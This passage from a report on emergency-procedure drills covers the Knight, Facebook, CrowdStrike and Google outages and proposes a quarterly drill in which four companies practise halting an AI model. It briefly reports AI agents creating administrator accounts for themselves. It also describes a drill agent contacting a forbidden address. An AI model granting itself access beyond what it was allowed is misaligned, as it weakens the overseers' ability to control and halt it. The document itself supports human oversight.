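The three failures show at least ten ways in which a gap can arise:

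1. A change reaches most machines but not all of them. Knight updated seven servers out of eight.
2. An abandoned part of the system can still start. Knight left Power Peg on its servers for nine years.
3. Warnings go to people who have no duty to read them. Knight's staff received 97 emails before the market opened.
4. Nobody has a rule for stopping, so staff try to repair a system that is still doing damage. Knight's router traded for 45 minutes.
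5. A standard remedy is wrong for the actual fault. Knight's rollback spread the problem to servers that had been working.
6. Everyone relies on an automatic safeguard that doesn't work. Facebook's audit tool let the command through.
7. Recovery depends on what has failed. Facebook's engineers lost their investigation tools along with the network.
8. Rehearsals leave out the largest failure. Facebook had practised losing a region but never the whole backbone.
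9. One class of change is exempt from the usual precautions, and its tests share its mistaken assumptions. CrowdStrike sent its rapid updates to everyone at once, after checks that never exercised the 21st input.
10. The organisation that caused the damage can't repair it alone. CrowdStrike withdrew its update in 78 minutes, but its customers needed days to restore their computers.

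## How Google tests its emergency procedures

Since 2006 Google has deliberately broken its own systems to test whether its emergency procedures work. Site reliability engineers, the staff who keep its services running, founded the programme, called Disaster Recovery Testing (DiRT), according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. Google tries to find its false assumptions while the people who can fix them are standing by, rather than during a real failure, as Knight, Facebook and CrowdStrike did. It has found many this way, but a faulty update still took down much of its cloud in June 2025.

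### What Google switches off

Kripa Krishnan, who ran Google's emergency testing programme, described it in *Weathering the Unexpected* (Krishnan, 2012). Once a year, over several days, hundreds of engineers and operations staff take part in the tests. In the mildest, a tester phones the engineer on duty and asks how they would restore a database. In the most severe, the organisers cut off real data centres and offices without notice. An invented disaster links the tests. *Google Vs. Zombies* (Claburn, 2013) recounts that in the 2007 scenario, zombies took over a data centre. Krishnan told Claburn that because zombies go after people, the emergency becomes more of a people problem than a machine problem.

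Teams write tests for their own services. A central technical team reviews every test, designs the biggest ones and causes the larger outages itself. Krishnan recommends involving senior engineers from several departments, because they know which services depend on which. Coordinators schedule the tests so that they don't interfere with one another.

The organisers also bar key experts and managers from taking part, so everyone else has to cope without them. A drill held before June 2026 without Anthropic's chief executive would have made participants ask which deputies the government would accept.

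In one test, the organisers simulated an earthquake near Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, by taking down a data centre that housed internal systems. Some teams tried to move their services to their own workstations, but this failed because the organisers had also disconnected the headquarters. The outage also broke login systems in ways few people had expected and locked most teams out of their workstations. Offices elsewhere needed to take over the alerts, but the setting that redirected alerts depended on a system that was down. An approvals system moved successfully to another site but was useless there, because the critical approvers were all in Mountain View and nobody else could change the list of approvers.

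Staff had trouble with written plans too. Krishnan concludes that "copious documentation on how something should work doesn't mean anyone will use it." In the first test of the emergency communications plan, only one person found the plan and joined the right conference call. In the next test, more than 100 people found it, and Google learned that the conference line held only 40. During a simulated power cut, staff at a data centre had to buy diesel while the people who usually approved spending were unavailable. They didn't know where to find the emergency spending procedure, and one employee offered to put a six-figure sum on his own credit card.

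Google built up to the simulated earthquake gradually. Its early tests had to be safe and cause no disruption, and some weren't very useful, but they got teams used to taking part. The first major outage it tested was the loss of the servers that manage its source code. Companies that have never rehearsed together could also start with a harmless test of whether each can reach the others at night.

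### How a drill ends

Every test needs a plan for undoing it. Engineers can try a new test in a sandbox first, although the sandbox's settings may differ from those of the real system. During the exercise, staff in a command centre, most of them technical experts, monitor all the tests and reverse any that get out of control. A team that knows its service would fail a test may skip it, but Google still counts the service as having failed. A team may not skip a test on the grounds that its service passed last time.

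A fictionalised account by Google engineer Tom Limoncelli, written to accompany Krishnan's article, shows how Google follows up its findings. An engineer restoring a database discovers that one command in the instructions now needs extra information, and that the database has outgrown the space set aside for restoring it. The instructions were right when written, and only running them revealed that they were out of date. The tester files a fault report for each problem, with a tag for that year's exercise, and several people monitor everything with that tag over the following months.

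The plan for undoing a test can also fail. Google's *Emergency Response* describes a drill in which engineers blocked access to one test database out of a hundred. Within minutes, staff and outside users lost access to important systems. The engineers aborted the drill, but they couldn't reverse the change because nobody had tried the reversal in a test environment. They restored access within an hour using another method they had tested. They also didn't follow a new incident procedure, which Google had introduced a few weeks earlier and hadn't yet explained widely. Google now requires the undo steps to be tested thoroughly before a drill on this scale. Krishnan acknowledges that DiRT has caused accidental outages and, in some cases, cost the company revenue.

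Netflix causes smaller failures more often than Google does, using a method engineers call fault injection. Its program Chaos Monkey, created in 2010, shuts down servers in its cloud at random, according to InfoQ (2025). Later tools slow down connections or simulate the loss of a much larger part of the cloud, and since 2014 Netflix has been able to control more precisely where a fault occurs. These tests soon show programmers whether their service depends on a single server, but they give staff little practice at ordering a halt or telephoning another company. Krishnan recommends constant tests for routine failures and DiRT for complicated ones that involve several teams.

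Fault injection is also becoming available to businesses that would struggle to build it themselves. In August 2026, *Simplify your resilience testing strategy with Fault Injection Testing* (Owen, 2026) announced a preview of such a service for Google's cloud customers. A deployer could use a similar tool to cut its connection to a model and see whether its product switches to the fallback.

### The outage of 12 June 2025

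A Google program called Service Control checks whether requests to the company's cloud are authorised and within the customer's quota. On 29 May 2025 Google added a new quota check to the program, releasing the code one region at a time as a precaution. The code had a fault that would appear only when it read a certain kind of policy. Nobody introduced such a policy during the release, so the faulty part never ran.

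At about 10.45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, an update added a policy with blank fields, and Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control crashed in every region, restarted and crashed again. The new code came with an emergency switch, which Google calls a red button, for turning off the faulty check. According to Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reproduced in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), engineers were investigating within 2 minutes, knew the cause within 10, had the switch ready after about 25 and had applied it everywhere within 40.

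The engineers therefore spent about 10 minutes finding the fault and about 30 preparing and applying a switch that already existed. If the switch had been ready when they found the fault, and applying it had still taken 15 minutes, they would have finished in about 25 minutes. Google doesn't explain what the preparation involved or whether anyone had rehearsed it. Its engineers had already recommended having a "big red button" and fully testing recovery tools before an emergency (Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, in *Lessons Learned from Two Decades of Site Reliability Engineering*).

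Restarting took longer than switching off. In some of the larger regions, many copies of Service Control started together and overloaded their shared database. Each copy should have waited for a random time before trying again, and longer after each failure. If 6,000 copies spread their requests randomly over ten minutes, the database receives about ten a second instead of 6,000 in one second. Service Control had no such delay, so engineers slowed the restarts themselves and sent some of the traffic to other databases. The us-central1 region took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025) puts the disruption to that company's software development services at 2 hours and 56 minutes, more than four times as long as Google took to complete the switch-off.

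Google didn't notify customers until about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had taken down its status page. Some customers' own monitoring ran on Google's cloud and failed too, so they had no warning from either source.

Google's report doesn't mention DiRT, but it gives some idea of what the company had prepared for. Staff responded quickly, diagnosed the fault well and had an off switch. They had apparently not tested the new check with a faulty policy, restarted a large region under these conditions, or made sure they could publish a notice while the cloud was down. Facebook, by contrast, had practised a gradual restart before its 2021 outage.

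Two of these weaknesses had caused problems at Google before. In February 2017 a login failure signed millions of users out of their accounts, and Walcer and colleagues recall that teams had expected to manage the incident over Google's own chat and video services. In an earlier failure, a change to the company's defences against abuse made many of its systems crash repeatedly. Google had carefully tested the new feature, but not with one rare setting that a later change used. The company drew the right lessons from both failures and published them, yet similar faults remained in other systems, so after a drill somebody has to look for the same fault in systems that took no part.

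One remedy Google plans is to make Service Control "fail open", so that requests still go through when a check breaks. That makes sense for a quota, where the worst result is that a customer uses too much, but if a safety filter failed open, the model would run without it. In February 2026, a configuration change to the filtering service for all Gemini models disrupted access for nearly two hours, according to Google Cloud (2026). Customers received errors until engineers reversed the change. A joint plan should specify whether the model keeps running when each safeguard fails, and a drill should test whether the system follows the plan.

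### Methods for narrowing the procedure gap

The three software failures showed that a gap can have many causes, and no single method addresses them all. Each method below also requires resources and can create new problems.

Staff can write emergency steps as a program and run it routinely, instead of leaving them in a document that people read only in an emergency. Someone has to update the program whenever a host changes its systems, and staff who only run the program may forget how to do the steps by hand. A mistake in the program also spreads quickly. During a routine test of its automation, Google submitted two requests to retire the same group of servers. The second produced an empty list of machines, which the database treated as a list of all machines, and the program began erasing small server sites around the world. Engineers disabled the automation and moved users to larger sites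 within an hour, but restoring most of the lost capacity took three days. A similar flaw in a program for halting an AI model could stop everything a host runs if the model name were left blank. The program should reject a blank name and show how many copies it is about to stop.

Automatic checks can compare the real settings with the documented ones. A host could check every day that the copies of a model on its machines match the list in the joint plan. These checks need access to sensitive systems, and they raise false alarms whenever staff make a temporary change. They may also measure the wrong thing. On 14 October 2026, a quarterly generator test at one of Google's British data centres revealed faults, and staff disconnected one of two power feeds for repairs. Six days later the other feed failed. The controller didn't start the generators because it was measuring voltage on the far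 side of the open switch, where it detected power that wasn't reaching the building. Its backup ran the same logic. The batteries ran out within minutes, and Google Cloud puts the main disruption at 6 hours and 8 minutes. The quarterly test hadn't covered the condition the site was in during the repairs.

Recovery tools should work when the main system doesn't. Google keeps secure rooms with backup access to its systems, and command-line tools that can undo a change when the usual interfaces are unavailable. Both worked during the crash that followed the change to its abuse defences, although Google found that engineers needed to know the tools better and test them more often. Separate tools require extra equipment and training, even though people rarely use them, and they give intruders another way in. OpenAI's agents created administrator accounts for themselves in July 2026, and similar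 agents could exploit an emergency login that nobody was monitoring. Every use of such a login should raise an alert. For a joint plan, the tools could be as simple as printed phone numbers and a conference line that runs on neither host's cloud.

Unannounced drills show how staff react when they aren't expecting trouble. About ten Google engineers attack internal targets without warning, according to Business Insider. Such drills interrupt other work, tire people out and sometimes break real services. They can also coincide with a real incident. O'Reilly's *Starting the Exercise* describes a drill at OFA, Barack Obama's campaign organisation, where a real fault began affecting payments just as the organisers were about to start. Engineers filled the chat room asking whether it was part of the test. Somebody must be able to answer immediately, and until they do, staff should treat every alert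 as real. Companies could announce the fortnight of a drill but keep the hour secret.

Expiry dates can stop people from relying on old instructions. Each step in the plan would carry the date when someone last ran it successfully, and it would lose its approved status after 90 days without another success. A plan with 40 steps would need about 160 tests a year, or three a week, and staff may run them under the easiest conditions just to renew the date. Worse, someone in a real emergency might refuse to use an expired step when there is nothing better. An expired date should mean that the step is unproven, and the person in charge should still be free to use it.

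Google has recently begun practising its emergency procedures much more often. After the British outage, it had staff at the site practise the revised procedure twice per shift. After a power and cooling failure in the Netherlands in July 2026, the team that runs one of its storage services planned a monthly joint emergency drill with the data centre team, according to Google Cloud (2026). Frequent drills should make people faster, but they may also get used to one version of the emergency.

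### A quarterly drill for four companies

Suppose Alder, a developer, runs a model at two hosts, Elm and Fir, and Hazel, a deployer, uses the model to book appointments for clinics. In a drill every quarter, the four companies halt a test copy of the model, which runs at both hosts and handles invented patients. The hosts' software rejects any drill order that names the model real customers use.

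One controller at each company knows the scenario. Everyone else knows only the two-week period in which the drill will happen. The controllers bar Alder's head of incident response from taking part. The day before the drill, they check that they can restore the test copy. Any controller can end the drill by saying an agreed phrase, and must do so if a real incident begins or if errors for real customers double for two minutes.

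At 2.10 a.m. on a Saturday, an agent running on the test copy at Elm connects to a forbidden internet address. The controllers time the same six intervals that make up a real halt.

| Interval | Evidence that it has ended | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Someone at Elm acknowledges the alert | 15 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Tracing | Elm and Alder identify the model, version and account | 30 minutes | 22 minutes |
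| Deciding | Alder's deputy orders the halt | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Telling | Each host calls Alder back to verify the order | 5 minutes | Elm 2, Fir 4 |
| Executing | Each host measures no remaining activity from the model | 20 minutes | Elm 8, Fir 31 |
| Confirming | Outside test requests fail, old keys don't work and the logs are intact | 10 minutes | Elm 5, Fir 6 |

Detecting, tracing and deciding take 37 minutes. Elm needs another 15 and Fir another 41, so the halt is complete after 78 minutes, at 3.28 a.m. That is within the 90 minutes allowed for all the steps together, but Fir spends 31 minutes on a step with a limit of 20, which a report that gave only the total would not show. Fir has added a group of servers since the last drill, and they are missing from the list that its shutdown program uses. An engineer notices that the model is still answering requests, finds the servers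 and stops them by hand.

Hazel has 10 minutes from the order to switch to an older model and cancel its agents' unfinished work. It switches models in 7 minutes, but a separate program keeps retrying the old tasks and sends appointment reminders to two invented patients, so Hazel also fails.

The companies then practise the restart by bringing the test copy back at 10% of its normal load, then 50%, then 100%, holding each level for ten minutes. The restart passes only if the databases behind the test copy stay below 70% of capacity throughout. This rehearsal could reveal the kind of overload that Google had in June 2025.

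Within two working days, the controllers enter each fault in a shared list with an owner and a deadline. Fir has 30 days to make its program find running copies automatically, and must then repeat its part of the halt. Until Fir passes, the joint plan lists its shutdown step as unproven. In next quarter's exercise, the problem will start at Fir, and Alder's chat system will be down.

This drill doesn't use the controls for the real model, which may have different permissions. Once a year, the companies could halt the real model for 1% of its traffic at one host, limited to customers who have agreed to take part. They would learn more from that, but it could cause a real outage for those customers.

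### How much a clean record proves

If the four companies fix these faults and then complete 12 drills without a failure, which would take three years, their record would be encouraging but couldn't rule out a fairly high failure rate.

If each halt independently fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

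(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 12 drills, 3/*n* gives 25% and the exact formula gives about 22%. That 22% is the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with the record, and the true rate may well be much lower. But a procedure that failed one time in five would still pass all 12 drills about 7% of the time.

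To bring the bound down to 5%, the companies would need 59 clean drills, which would take almost 15 years at four a year. For 1% they would need 299, or almost 75 years. They can test individual steps much faster. If Fir's program halts a small test copy every night, it can reach 299 clean runs in under a year. Those runs would be good evidence about the program, but not about whether Alder's deputy answers the phone.

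The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. If Fir rebuilds its servers after the eighth drill, only the last four drills test the new system, and four clean drills give an upper bound of about 53%. Repeating one scenario can also hide a fault, because every run may fail to trigger it, as happened with CrowdStrike's earlier releases. Varying the scenarios makes the companies more likely to find such a fault, but the 22% bound then applies to the average failure rate across the scenarios they tried, so one of them could still fail much more often.
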